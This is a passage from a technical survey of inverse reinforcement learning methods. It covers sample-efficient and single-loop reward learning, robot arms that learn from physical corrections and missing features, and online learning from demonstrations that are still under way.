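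They tried four pessimistic algorithms on the same four tasks and counted the iterations until the learner held 90% of the expert's performance for five iterations in a row. In 14 of the 16 combinations of algorithm and task, the pessimistic algorithm needed fewer iterations on average than a learner with expert data in memory but no pessimism. Both exceptions were on HalfCheetah. The largest improvement was on Walker2d, from 597 iterations to 6. On a small maze, the pessimistic learner reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for expert data in memory alone.

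The walking tasks used about 64 expert runs each, so the saving is again in interaction, not demonstrations. Pessimism may also be the wrong assumption when the learner cannot move as the expert does and must reach the same goal another way.

### Updating the reward before the inner loop finishes

Another way to save computation is to stop the inner loop early. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues proposed a single-loop method for maximum likelihood IRL, which looks for the reward whose best policy makes the expert's actions most probable. As Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method alternates one step of policy improvement with one small update of the reward. If the reward changes slowly enough, the policy stays close to the best one for the current reward and never has to be retrained from scratch.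 The method has a finite-time convergence guarantee, and the alternation also suits a live stream of data.

Sevriukov and colleagues take the opposite approach and make each reward update more accurate. A change in the reward φ affects the expert's likelihood only through the policy parameters θ that the inner loop finds. The exact gradient, called a hypergradient, has to follow this chain:

∇_φ L = −(∂²J/∂φ∂θ) (∂²J/∂θ²)⁻¹ ∇_θ L

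L is the loss on the expert's actions and J is the loss that the inner loop minimises. The second factor is difficult to compute because it requires inverting a matrix, which has 100 million entries for a policy with 10,000 parameters.

The researchers prove that, once the inner loop has found the exact optimum, this matrix is proportional to the policy's Fisher information. The Fisher information is an average of products of the gradients of log π(a|s), which the program can estimate from sampled actions. They then keep only a compressed summary of these gradients, which with 64 rows needs about 640,000 entries instead of 100 million.

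Compression has brought modest gains so far, making each reward update at most 1.29 times as fast as with the full matrix and cutting peak memory by a factor of at most 1.31. With 24 hours of training each, the compressed method and the single-loop method both balanced a pole perfectly. On a continuous control task, policies trained on their learned rewards scored −28.6 and −25.4 respectively, compared with −23.2 for the expert. The hypergradient method's reward ranked whole paths more accurately, with a correlation of 0.97 against 0.91. It also needed far fewer reward updates, but each one requires a full inner loop, so the total time was similar.

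### Learning a value function directly

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the separate search for a policy under each reward. Under the maximum entropy model, the value Q of an action and the value V of a state satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

and the expert chooses each action with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Any candidate Q therefore gives a policy immediately. IQ-Learn trains Q until that policy fits the demonstrations, and then obtains the reward by subtraction as Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

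Swamy and colleagues object that Q depends on the environment as well as the reward. The learner has to use data and computation to learn how the environment behaves, then subtract that knowledge to recover the reward, and errors in the subtraction end up in the reward. They also doubt that the method would give consistent rewards for demonstrations from environments that behave differently. Ordinary IRL can combine such demonstrations because it plans separately in each environment.

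### Classification followed by regression

GenPQR needs only recorded moves. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) start from log π(a|s), the simplest reward that Cao and colleagues' formula allows. A classifier that predicts the expert's actions therefore provides a reward immediately.

This reward is enough to compare policies while the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Finding out what the expert values requires additional information, which GenPQR takes in the form

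Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s)

The designer chooses the action probabilities μ and must know the average reward g under them. An anchor action is the special case in which μ always picks the same action. In medicine, μ could instead be standard care, and g its average outcome in past records. GenPQR has three steps.

1. Train a classifier to estimate π(a|s), and take the logarithm.
2. Use repeated regression on the recorded moves to solve Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q(s′, b)].
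3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

Step 2 evaluates the fixed policy μ, while an ordinary inner loop has to search for the best policy. GenPQR also runs this evaluation only once, because the classifier does not change afterwards.

For example, suppose a robot can wait in a corridor or walk to a workshop, where it can wait or work. The reward is −1 for walking, 1 for working and 0 for waiting. With γ = 0.9, an expert under the maximum entropy model walks 67% of the time in the corridor and works 73% of the time in the workshop. The 67% figure could suggest that the expert likes walking. If waiting is the anchor action, step 2 gives waiting a Q of −11.21 in the corridor and −13.13 in the workshop. The Q of walking is log 0.67 − 0.9 × 13.13, or about −12.21. Subtracting the Q of waiting in the corridor gives a reward of −1 for walking, so GenPQR correctly finds that the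 expert dislikes walking and does it to reach the workshop.

Van der Laan and colleagues compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that estimates the anchor action's value from the moves where the expert took that action. With 200 recorded paths and a rare anchor action, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. GenPQR also took about 29% less time. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The comparison does not measure how much time either method saves over a full inner loop.

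Because the method needs less interaction, it depends more on the recordings. If the expert almost never takes a particular action, the estimate of that action's log-probability is very uncertain, and step 2 carries this error into the values of other states. The method therefore works badly with an expert who behaves almost deterministically, even though such an expert is easy to copy.

### Many tasks with a few shared rewards

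A company with thousands of users would have to run GenPQR thousands of times, often with few recordings of each person. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce both problems by assuming that people's choices have a common structure. For person i, the log-probability of each action relative to a reference action a₀ is a weighted sum of k shared functions:

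log π_i(a|s) − log π_i(a₀|s) = Σⱼ W_ij φⱼ(s, a)

One classifier learns the functions φⱼ and the weights W_ij from everyone's data. GenPQR's second and third steps are linear apart from a constant offset, so the program can apply them to each shared function once and then combine the results:

r_i(s, a) ≈ Σⱼ W_ij rⱼ(s, a) + b(s, a)

The offset b is the same for everyone. With four shared functions, 128 people need about four rounds of regression instead of 128, and a new person adds only four weights. Each person's reward is linear, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, but the functions it combines are learned from data and can be neural networks. The formula is approximate because it leaves out the term that makes each person's probabilities add up to 1. Including this term made little or no difference to accuracy.

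Tran and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a maze, a driving task and a recommender system. When the number of tasks rose from 8 to 128, separate GenPQR runs took roughly 16 times as long, while the shared method would take about 1.8 times as long, based on its measured growth rate. At 128 tasks, the shared method was 13 times faster than separate runs on driving, 6 times faster on the maze and 4 times faster on the recommender.

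Sharing also means that each person needs to give fewer demonstrations, because one person's recordings can cover states that another never visited. In the recommender test, the learned rewards for these unvisited states had a correlation of 0.78 with the true rewards, compared with 0.18 when GenPQR was run separately for each person. The method requires the people who visit each state to differ enough, as a group, to reveal all the shared functions. The tests also suited the method, because the researchers built every reward from the same four hidden preferences.

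The recommender also provides a test of IQ-Learn under changed conditions. The researchers gradually removed each user's favourite genre, which pushed the new policies into states that the user's data did not cover. For every extra 10 percentage points of time in such states, the score fell by about 17 points with IQ-Learn and 18 with separate GenPQR runs, but did not clearly fall with the shared method. Because the score fell about as much with GenPQR as with IQ-Learn, missing data are a more likely cause of IQ-Learn's decline than its reliance on a value function.

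### Learning a reward on a physical robot

All the experiments so far ran in simulation, where millions of steps are practical. A robot arm can make only a few thousand moves in an hour, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt.

*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the policy in adversarial IRL with a planner. At every step the planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, and scores the predictions with the learned reward. It then averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with better scores. On a simulated vehicle with four demonstrations, the planner reached the goal from many more unfamiliar starting points than a policy trained with GAIL. For a test on a real robot, the researchers recorded one path in the real world but trained the method in simulation.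 They also had to supply a model of the vehicle's movement.

In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) removed both the simulator and the supplied model. Their program, MPAIL2, starts with untrained networks and learns everything on the robot itself. "Online" in the title refers to the robot's interaction, not to a live demonstration.

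MPAIL2 trains five networks together:

- An encoder compresses each observation, including 64 by 64 pixel camera images, into a short list of numbers z.
- A world model predicts the next z from the current one and an action.
- The reward network scores each change from z to z′.
- The value network estimates the reward beyond the planner's horizon.
- A policy network suggests some of the sequences that the planner considers.

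The reward network maximises

E_demo[r(z, z′)] − E_robot[r(z, z′)] − penalty

where the first average is over the demonstrations and the second over everything the robot has done so far. The penalty keeps the reward from changing too sharply between similar inputs. The expert's commands do not appear in this formula, so the learner needs to see only what happened.

People operated the robots to record the demonstrations. A Franka arm then learned to push a block and to put a mug on a plate, and a Kinova arm learned to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the best version saved during training and the second is for the last version saved.

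| Method | Also receives | Push block (%) | Pick and place (%) | Mug on plate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2 | – | 100 / 62 | 82 / 68 | 55 / 35 |
| MPAIL2 without the planner | – | 64 / 34 | 16 / 16 | 4 / 2 |
| MPAIL2 without planner or world model | – | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Behavioural cloning | Expert's actions | 94 | 12 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning with demonstrations | Expert's actions and a reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

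MPAIL2 learned pick-and-place in under 40 minutes, including resets and computation. Early on, it behaved like the cloned policy and continued the demonstrated motion even after missing the object. After about 10 minutes, it had learned to retry the grasp without anyone rewarding it for doing so.

The best versions' results overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose those versions afterwards by their success rates. Someone who stopped at the end of training would get the second figure in each cell. By that figure, MPAIL2 is clearly better than cloning at pick and place, about equal with the mug, and worse at pushing the block. The zeros for reinforcement learning partly reflect the short training time, since Han and colleagues did not train it to convergence on the robots. The same algorithm did well on simulated tasks when it received the exact state instead of images.

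The planner and the world model both reduce the interaction needed for training by letting the robot predict the results of actions before taking them. Early in training, the planner's actions succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the policy's. Once the reward had settled, the policy did better than the planner, so the researchers suggest switching to the policy later in training.

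Training on one task also shortened training on the next. After learning to push a block in one direction, the robot took 20 minutes to reach 90% success in the opposite direction. A robot starting from untrained networks took 50 minutes to reach 88%. When the demonstrations were only video from a fixed camera beside the table, MPAIL2 pushed the block successfully 63% of the time, compared with 26% for a cloned policy that also received the expert's actions. The videos showed the robot itself, so the experiment did not test learning from video of a person doing the task.

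## A robot arm corrected by hand: learning a missing feature

MPAIL2 took tens of minutes of practice to learn a task. Someone who sees a robot arm about to carry coffee over a laptop can't wait that long, but can push the arm aside. Most controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way like a spring and then returns to its planned path. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the robot instead treats the push as evidence about the reward and updates the reward weights while the arm is still moving.

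### From a push to new weights

The reward is linear, so a path ζ earns w·Φ(ζ), where Φ(ζ) is the total of each feature along the path. A push acts at only one point, so the program first estimates the whole path that the person might want:

ζ_H = ζ_R + μA⁻¹u

Here ζ_R is the planned path and u is the push, which is zero except at the time step when it is applied. μ sets the size of the change, and the matrix A links neighbouring points so that the path bends smoothly and its two ends stay fixed.

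The program assumes that people tend to choose paths with a high reward and avoid unnecessary effort. Calculating the exact probability of ζ_H would mean comparing it with every possible path, so Losey and colleagues use an approximation that compares it only with the planned one. They also assume that the right weights are probably close to the current ones. The penalty for effort doesn't depend on the weights and drops out, so the new weights w′ maximise

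w′·[Φ(ζ_H) − Φ(ζ_R)] − ‖w′ − w‖²/(2α)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w′ = w + α[Φ(ζ_H) − Φ(ζ_R)]

where α is the step size. If the features carry costs instead of rewards, the plus becomes a minus.

For example, suppose an arm carries a cup 1.2 metres across a table in six equal steps, at a height of 0.6 metres. One feature is effort, the sum of the squared step lengths, and the other is the height summed over the path's seven points. The height weight starts at zero, so the arm moves in a straight line. A person then pushes the middle point down by 0.3 metres. With a simple choice of A, the five points between the ends drop by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres.

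| | Effort | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Total on the planned path | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Total on the pushed path | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Difference | +0.06 | −0.9 |
| Weight before the push | −10 | 0 |
| Weight after the push (α = 1) | −9.94 | −0.9 |

The best path under the new weights dips by about 0.2 metres in the middle, and a second push would lower it further. Since the weights have changed as well as the path, the arm will stay lower for the rest of the task.

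The update takes little computation because it needs only the feature totals of two paths. The maximum entropy gradient needs an inner loop to compute an average over many paths, but the update uses a single planned path instead. The robot still has to replan after each push, but it needs only one new path, not a policy for every state. In a small simulation by Losey and colleagues, the loss of reward on a normalised scale was 0.62 with the update and 0.55 with a fuller Bayesian solution.

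With a neural network reward, the update has no such simple solution. A single push could also change the network's output in many unrelated states.

### What happened when people pushed a real arm

Losey and colleagues tested the update with ten people, who corrected a seven-jointed arm when it tilted a cup, held it too high or moved it over a laptop. The learning arm needed less force and less time in contact than an arm that gave way and then returned to its path, and its movements were closer to the desired ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated its understanding of the task at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other arm, but they found it no more predictable. The researchers had shown participants which path to aim for, so the study measured how easily people could convey an assigned preference rather than their own.

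People rarely change only one thing when they push a robot arm. Pulling a cup down may also tilt it, and the update then changes the weight on tilt too. Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the feature that changed most. In a second study with 12 people, this gave more accurate weights when the weights on both height and tilt were wrong at the start. When only the height weight was wrong, it protected the tilt weight but learned the height weight less accurately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead infers the weights from a whole series of pushes, since a later push may be connected to an earlier one.

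### When the robot lacks the right feature

Suppose the person in the example wants the cup upright, but the robot has features only for effort and height. The person twists the arm's wrist and happens to lower the arm a little, reducing the total height by 0.3. The update then gives height a weight of −0.3, and the arm moves closer to the table, although nobody asked for that. The cup is still tilted, so the person twists again, perhaps raising the arm this time, and the weight moves back. Updating only the feature that changed most doesn't help, because it is still the wrong feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports this behavior on a real arm, whose path began to oscillate.

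Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much harm a missing feature can do. They assume that the true reward is w*·φ(s), with w* scaled to length 1, but that the learner sees only Aφ(s). In the simplest case, the matrix A just removes some of the features. The teaching risk is

ρ = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

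or the largest part of the reward that can change without the learner seeing any difference. When A only removes features, ρ is the length of the list of missing weights. If the true weights are −0.8 for height and −0.6 for tilt, a robot with no tilt feature has a teaching risk of 0.6.

If the learner matches the expert's totals for the features it sees to within ε, its true value differs from the expert's by less than

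ε/σ + ρD

D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ is 1 when A only removes features. Better matching reduces the first term but not the second. This bound is a worst-case limit, like the earlier one for rewards that no weighted sum of the features can express.

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor of five cells, with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell, so the teaching risk is 1, the highest possible value. An expert who always goes to the right end visits the middle cell as often as one who always goes to the left end, so a perfect demonstration could teach the learner to go the wrong way. A demonstration that stays near the middle earns less but guarantees a better result in the worst case.

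A better remedy is to give the learner the missing features. Haug and colleagues propose adding whichever one reduces the risk most, but their method requires a teacher who knows the true weights and what the learner can see. A robot doesn't know the true weights, so it needs another way to detect that a feature is missing.

### Testing whether the features explain a push

Bobu and colleagues' test looks for wasted effort. They assume that a person decides how the features should change and then pushes no harder than necessary. The program finds the smallest push u* that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount as the actual push u, and calculates

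β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of joints and λ is the weight on effort. Take k = 7, λ = 1 and a push of size 5. If the smallest sufficient push has size 4.9, β̂ is about 3.5, and the known features explain the push well. If a push of size 1 would have done, β̂ is about 0.15, and most of the effort was probably meant for something else.

The researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and used them to convert β̂ into a probability p that the known features explain a push. The update becomes

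w′ = w + αp[Φ(ζ_H) − Φ(ζ_R)]

so the robot largely ignores a push that it can't explain. In a study with 12 people, this brought the arm's path significantly closer to the desired one when the relevant feature was missing, and made no significant difference when it was present. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes but did not rate the robot as better at the task. That is unsurprising, because neither version could learn what they wanted.

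The test can miss an absent feature if it is correlated with one that the robot has. In another experiment, 12 people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of their paths also avoided a laptop, and the program inferred with high confidence that avoiding the laptop was the goal. A high score therefore does not show that the features are complete. A low score is still a useful warning, though a clumsy push can also cause one.

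### Teaching the feature separately

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduces FERL, a method in which a low score prompts the robot to ask for help. The person can then teach it the missing feature directly.

1. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot stops updating its weights and asks for feature traces.
2. For each trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low, such as from above the laptop to a comfortable distance away.
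3. The program trains a neural network on the traces. Its output φ_new(s) is the new feature.
4. The program adds φ_new to the weighted sum with a weight of zero.
5. It returns to the original push, updates the weight on the new feature and replans the path.

For most features, the person doesn't have to give any numbers. A more complex one, such as the space between two objects, also needs ratings of how high the feature is at the start and end of some traces. The network only has to predict which of two states has the higher value, using

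P(s > s′) = exp(φ_new(s)) / (exp(φ_new(s)) + exp(φ_new(s′)))

Training raises this probability for every pair of states in which s comes before s′ on the same trace. It also pushes the probability towards one half for pairs of starting states and pairs of end states, so that all traces run between the same high and low values. A trace of 31 states contains 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces provide 4,650 ordered pairs, plus 45 pairs of starting states and 45 pairs of end states.

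Traces also cover states that good demonstrations avoid. Each trace for this feature starts with the cup above the laptop. An expert who wants to protect the laptop never holds the cup there, so a network trained only on demonstrations has little direct evidence of how bad that position is.

#### Comparison with deep inverse reinforcement learning

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends FERL to robots that start with no features. The person teaches each feature with traces, then gives a few demonstrations to set the weights. The table compares both versions with a neural network reward trained by maximum entropy IRL. The score is the error in the learned reward over 10,000 arm positions, many far from the training data.

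| Who gave the traces | Features to learn | Result for FERL |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, on the real arm | One of three | Lower error with any amount of data |
| 12 novices, in a simulator | One of three | Lower error |
| Experts, on the real arm | All (one to three) | Lower error overall, but the network caught up on the one-feature task |
| 12 novices, in a simulator | All (one to three) | No significant difference |

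The neural network always learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, which gave it an advantage over features learned from the novices' traces. The novices had to drag a simulated arm with a mouse, and several found this frustrating. Their features were still much closer in quality to the experts' features than to random ones. All 12 novices had technical backgrounds. The researchers told them which features to teach, so the study does not show whether people could identify a missing feature themselves.

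The comparison also favours FERL in two ways. First, the true reward was always a weighted sum of features, as FERL assumes. Second, the traces isolated the one missing feature, while the neural network had to infer it from complete demonstrations. The results are therefore good evidence for asking people a more specific question, but weaker evidence that FERL's form of reward is better.

### What the division of labour costs

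FERL learns the nonlinear part of the reward in a separate, slower step and keeps the fast update linear. In the tasks with one missing feature, the known and missing features had equal weights, so the teaching risk was about 0.71. Learning the missing feature exactly would reduce this risk to zero, and each later push would only have to adjust a few weights.

The robot learns the weights in real time but not the new feature, because the person has to stop the task and record several traces. Simple features such as the distance to a laptop needed only about four traces, but a feature for the space between two objects needed more. The network also picked up chance correlations between positions and orientations when its inputs included both, so the researchers had to train each feature on one or the other.

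Later pushes can change the weight of a learned feature but not its shape. If the network has learned to avoid too wide an area around the laptop, a lower weight weakens the penalty everywhere, including directly above the laptop. With several noisy features these errors add up, which may explain the last row of the table. Bobu and colleagues suggest showing people the learned feature before the robot uses it, or checking whether the feature explains the original push.

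### Moving the objects instead of the arm

A trace can also leave it unclear which object matters. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) extends FERL so that the person can move the objects while the robot's motion stays the same. If the person moves only the laptop, the cup cannot explain the change.

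In the main model, a neural network scores each object from its type, its properties and its position relative to the robot's hand. A smooth version of the maximum then combines the scores into one feature. Because the position is relative, moving the laptop to the left changes the network's input in the same way as moving the hand to the right, so the network can learn from both kinds of trace.

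When a cup was beside the laptop, none of the models could identify the laptop from the arm's movements. When the traces moved the laptop instead, the main model learned a feature close to the true one, but FERL did not. Two other models, which pass information between objects in the scene, learned to avoid too wide an area.

A third test required the learned feature to combine two conditions, as in objectworld, because the robot should avoid the laptop only when it is carrying an open cup. FERL's inputs do not record whether the cup is open, so it produced the same feature for open and closed cups. The two models that pass information between objects had almost no error for the closed cup. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested how people would choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

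## Learning while the demonstration is still under way

Someone who pushes a robot arm wants it to change its behaviour, but often a learner can only watch an expert who is busy with something else, such as a guard on patrol or a person walking through a building. To learn online, the learner must then update its estimate of the reward after each action, before the next one begins.

### Updating the reward after every action

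In *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, Li and Burdick (2017) update the reward parameters θ each time the expert acts, then discard the observation. They use the Boltzmann model, which bases the probability P(a | s) of each action on Q(s, a), the best total reward obtainable after it. The program takes one gradient step that makes the observed action more probable:

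θ ← θ + α∇ log P(a | s)

This step requires the gradient of Q. The Bellman equation defines Q as the immediate reward plus the discounted Q of the best next action. A tiny change in θ can change which action is best, and at that point the maximum has no gradient. Li and Burdick therefore replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, such as

max(q₁, …, qₙ) ≈ (1/κ) log Σ exp(κqᵢ)

For two actions worth 4 and 5, this gives 5.31 when κ = 1 and almost exactly 5 when κ = 10. Taking the gradient of both sides of the smoothed Bellman equation gives

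∇Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′|s, a) [∇r(s′) + γ Σ p(a′|s′) ∇Q(s′, a′)]

where T gives the transition probabilities and p(a′|s′) is proportional to exp(κQ(s′, a′)). This has the same form as the Bellman equation itself, so the program can solve it with the same kind of repeated sweeps over the states. Li and Burdick call the method Bellman gradient iteration.

#### Linear and neural rewards over 150,000 actions

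Li and Burdick compared a linear reward with a small neural network on two 10 by 10 grids. One grid had a reward only in a corner, and the other was an objectworld with two objects. They generated 150,000 actions on each grid, moving the expert to a random cell every three actions, and measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards. The correlation rose with the number of actions for both the linear reward and the neural network.

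Their paper is inconsistent about whether the linear reward or the neural network learned faster. According to the text, the linear reward reached its best accuracy sooner, while the neural network became more accurate. According to the captions, the linear reward improved faster in the objectworld graph and the neural network improved faster in the other. The researchers chose the learning rates by hand, and the neural network's was 100 times larger, so the speeds depend on more than the form of the reward. On the corner grid, the linear reward had one feature per cell and could represent the true reward exactly, so any advantage for the neural network there must come from training.

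For every new action, the program still solves the whole environment, running value iteration over all the states and then a second set of sweeps for the gradient. It repeats this from 30 random starting points because the model's loss, unlike the linear maximum entropy loss, is not guaranteed to be convex. Processing 150,000 actions therefore takes 4.5 million full solutions of a 100-cell grid. The work per action grows with the size of the environment but not with the number of past actions, so this method takes less computation than refitting the reward to all the data. Li and Burdick describe the computation time as limited but do not report it.

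Another simulation involved a cleaning robot that watches where a resident walks and gives busy areas more attention. After 5,000 actions, a robot with a neural reward used less energy than one that cleaned the whole floor evenly. The simulation assumed that dirt follows the resident's true reward, which favours this approach.

### Learning in sessions

Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide learning into sessions and call the framework incremental IRL. Each session updates the previous reward estimate using the demonstrations that have arrived since. A session can be as short as one action. In an early method by Jin, Qian and colleagues, the program compares the observed action with the one it predicted and changes the reward in proportion to the difference in their values. Sessions are longer in Rhinehart and Kitani's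 2017 work with body cameras, each covering a person's activity up to the next goal. Learning can continue indefinitely or stop when a new session barely changes the likelihood of the demonstrations.

Arora and colleagues' own method extends maximum entropy IRL to experts who are sometimes out of sight. The program uses its current reward to estimate what happened in the hidden parts of each path, fits the reward to the completed paths, and repeats until the weights settle. It keeps a running average of the expert's feature totals:

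μ_new = (n μ_old + m μ_session) / (n + m)

where n is the number of earlier paths and m the number in this session. If nine paths average 2.0 on some feature and a tenth scores 3.0, the new average is 2.1. The program can then discard the old paths and start the next session from the current weights.

This average is exact when the learner sees everything. When some stretches are hidden, the old average includes guesses the learner made with older weights, and the learner cannot revise those guesses after discarding the paths.

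#### Guarantees

Arora and colleagues prove that a new session never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations once the earlier data greatly outnumber the new data. They also prove that, after n fully observed paths, the learned weights explain the demonstrations nearly as well as the true weights do. The gap in log-likelihood is at most ε, except with probability

δ = 2k exp(−nε²(1−γ)² / 2k²)

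where k is the number of features. With six features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 39,500 paths. Hidden stretches add a further error that shrinks as the program samples more ways to fill them in. The bound depends on the total number of paths and not on how the program divides them into sessions, so it gives no reason to expect incremental learning to be more accurate. The benefit has to come from computation time.

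#### Slipping past two guards

The researchers measured this benefit in a simulation where a robot must reach a goal without being seen by two guards patrolling a hallway. The robot watches the guards, who act as the experts, from a fixed position with a limited view. It learns their reward from six yes/no features, such as whether a guard is moving and which part of the building the guard is in. It then uses that reward to predict their movements and plan a route that avoids them, rather than to imitate them.

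Arora and colleagues compared incremental learning, which processed one path per session, with a batch version that processed all the paths together. The two were about equally accurate, although the incremental version was slightly worse with few demonstrations. The incremental version was faster, and its lead grew with the number of demonstrations until it was four times as fast.

The extra speed mattered because each run had a time limit. When the robot could see everything, it reached the goal unseen in about 65% of runs with incremental learning, while the batch version never exceeded 40%. The batch version ran out of time in more than half the runs when the view was poor, but in only 10% with a full view. Timeouts can therefore explain at most 10 points of the 25-point gap in success rates with a full view. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that other factors contributed.

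In each session of this experiment, the learner still needed a complete path and ran the fitting procedure until it converged, so it improved between patrols but not during one.

### Learning from one unfinished path

Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address the harder case of learning from a single path that has not ended. Their example is an armed attacker moving through a building, where rescuers need to know the attacker's goal before he or she reaches it. Their method, MERIT-IRL, starts learning at the first action and accepts any differentiable reward, including a neural network.

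#### Completing the expert's path

Comparing the expert's first t steps with the first t steps of the learner's policy treats the expert's current position as the end of the path. Suppose the expert starts in the middle of a seven-square corridor with an exit at each end and takes one step to the right. The only features record whether a path has reached the left or right exit. Neither the expert's one-step path nor the learner's reaches an exit, so the learner learns nothing from comparing them.

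MERIT-IRL completes the expert's path with the learner's own policy. Suppose this policy steps left or right at random. It has a one-half chance of reaching the right exit first from the middle, and a two-thirds chance from one square to the right. The completed path is therefore more likely to end at the right exit than a path the learner generates from the start, so the update raises the reward for that exit on average.

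This completion follows from the likelihood of the expert's actions. Under the maximum entropy model, log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and with deterministic moves Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′). Adding up the discounted log-probabilities of the actions so far gives

Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ γⁱ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ γⁱ r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁) − V(s₀)

because the values of all the states in between cancel. The term V(sₜ₊₁) is the value of continuing from where the expert is now, and its gradient is an average over paths that the learner's policy takes from there. The obvious approach leaves this term out.

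For each new action, the program makes one small change to the policy and one to the reward:

1. Improve the policy once under the current reward.
2. Run the policy from the expert's starting state to get a complete path.
3. Run it again from the expert's latest state and action, and join the result to the expert's path so far.
4. Take one gradient step that raises the reward along the joined path relative to the learner's own path.

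Zeng and colleagues' offline single-loop method also alternates single updates, but draws its data from complete recordings. In the online setting, each observation depends on the one before, which complicates the analysis. The updates are also noisy because the program runs the policy only once from each starting point.

#### A prior from related tasks

One unfinished path is very little data for a neural network, so Liu and Zhu add a penalty that keeps the parameters close to a prior θ̄. The loss for action t is

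Lₜ(θ) = −γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) + (λγᵗ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The program learns θ̄ beforehand from related tasks that have the same environment but different rewards. For each task, it fits a reward to one path, starting from θ̄ and using the same kind of penalty, and tests that reward on many other paths from the same expert. It then adjusts θ̄ to improve the average test result. Learning from a single path therefore depends on having many complete paths from other experts.

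#### Results

Liu and Zhu tested MERIT-IRL on three simulated robots, each with a target speed to maintain, and on simulated investors trading the 30 Dow Jones stocks at actual 2021 prices. The investors wanted profit but differed in how much price fluctuation they would accept. The table gives the average true reward over ten test tasks after the learner had seen the whole path.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker | Hopper | Stock market |
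|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERIT-IRL | −214.6 | −654.8 | −476.7 | 386.7 |
| Without the prior | −386.8 | −891.8 | −669.9 | 256.8 |
| Without path completion | −548.2 | −962.4 | −691.0 | 192.5 |
| Without either | −765.3 | −1,349.3 | −1,112.1 | 72.3 |
| Offline method with the complete path | −208.7 | −648.2 | −455.7 | 390.3 |
| Expert | −181.5 | −634.2 | −421.7 | 403.2 |

MERIT-IRL did nearly as well as an offline method given the complete path from the start. Removing path completion lowered the score more than removing the prior in every case, although the difference on Hopper was small. MERIT-IRL came close to the expert's performance after 400 to 600 of the 1,000 steps on the robots and after 140 of the 252 trading days.

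In a simulation of the attacker, the path to the goal took 140 steps. The learned reward did not reveal the goal after 40 steps, but it showed the goal's approximate location after 60 and its precise location after 80. The policy learned from those 80 steps reached the goal in every run.

The test tasks favoured the prior because their values fell inside the ranges of the related tasks. The related robot tasks had target speeds between 0 and 3, and the test speeds were between 1.5 and 2. For the investors, the limits on price fluctuation ranged from 30 to 60 in the related tasks and from 45 to 50 in the tests. An expert whose preferences lay outside the ranges of the related tasks would be a harder test, because the penalty would pull the learned reward away from the expert's true reward.

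Liu and Zhu designed the method to finish each update before the next action. They name the laptop they used but don't report how long each update took, so it is unclear whether the method could keep up with a real person.

#### Newer methods for live data

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents another method for learning neural rewards as demonstrations arrive. The method updates both the reward and the policy after each expert action, without storing whole paths, and is intended for uses with tight limits on memory and delay.

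All these methods assume that the expert already behaves well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers an expert that is a learning program still improving its behaviour by gradient steps. The observer uses the stream of estimates from the expert to track its reward in real time. The observer has to keep a constant step size, because with shrinking steps it would eventually stop responding to changes. It also can't choose where the expert evaluates its gradients.

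### Regret and local regret

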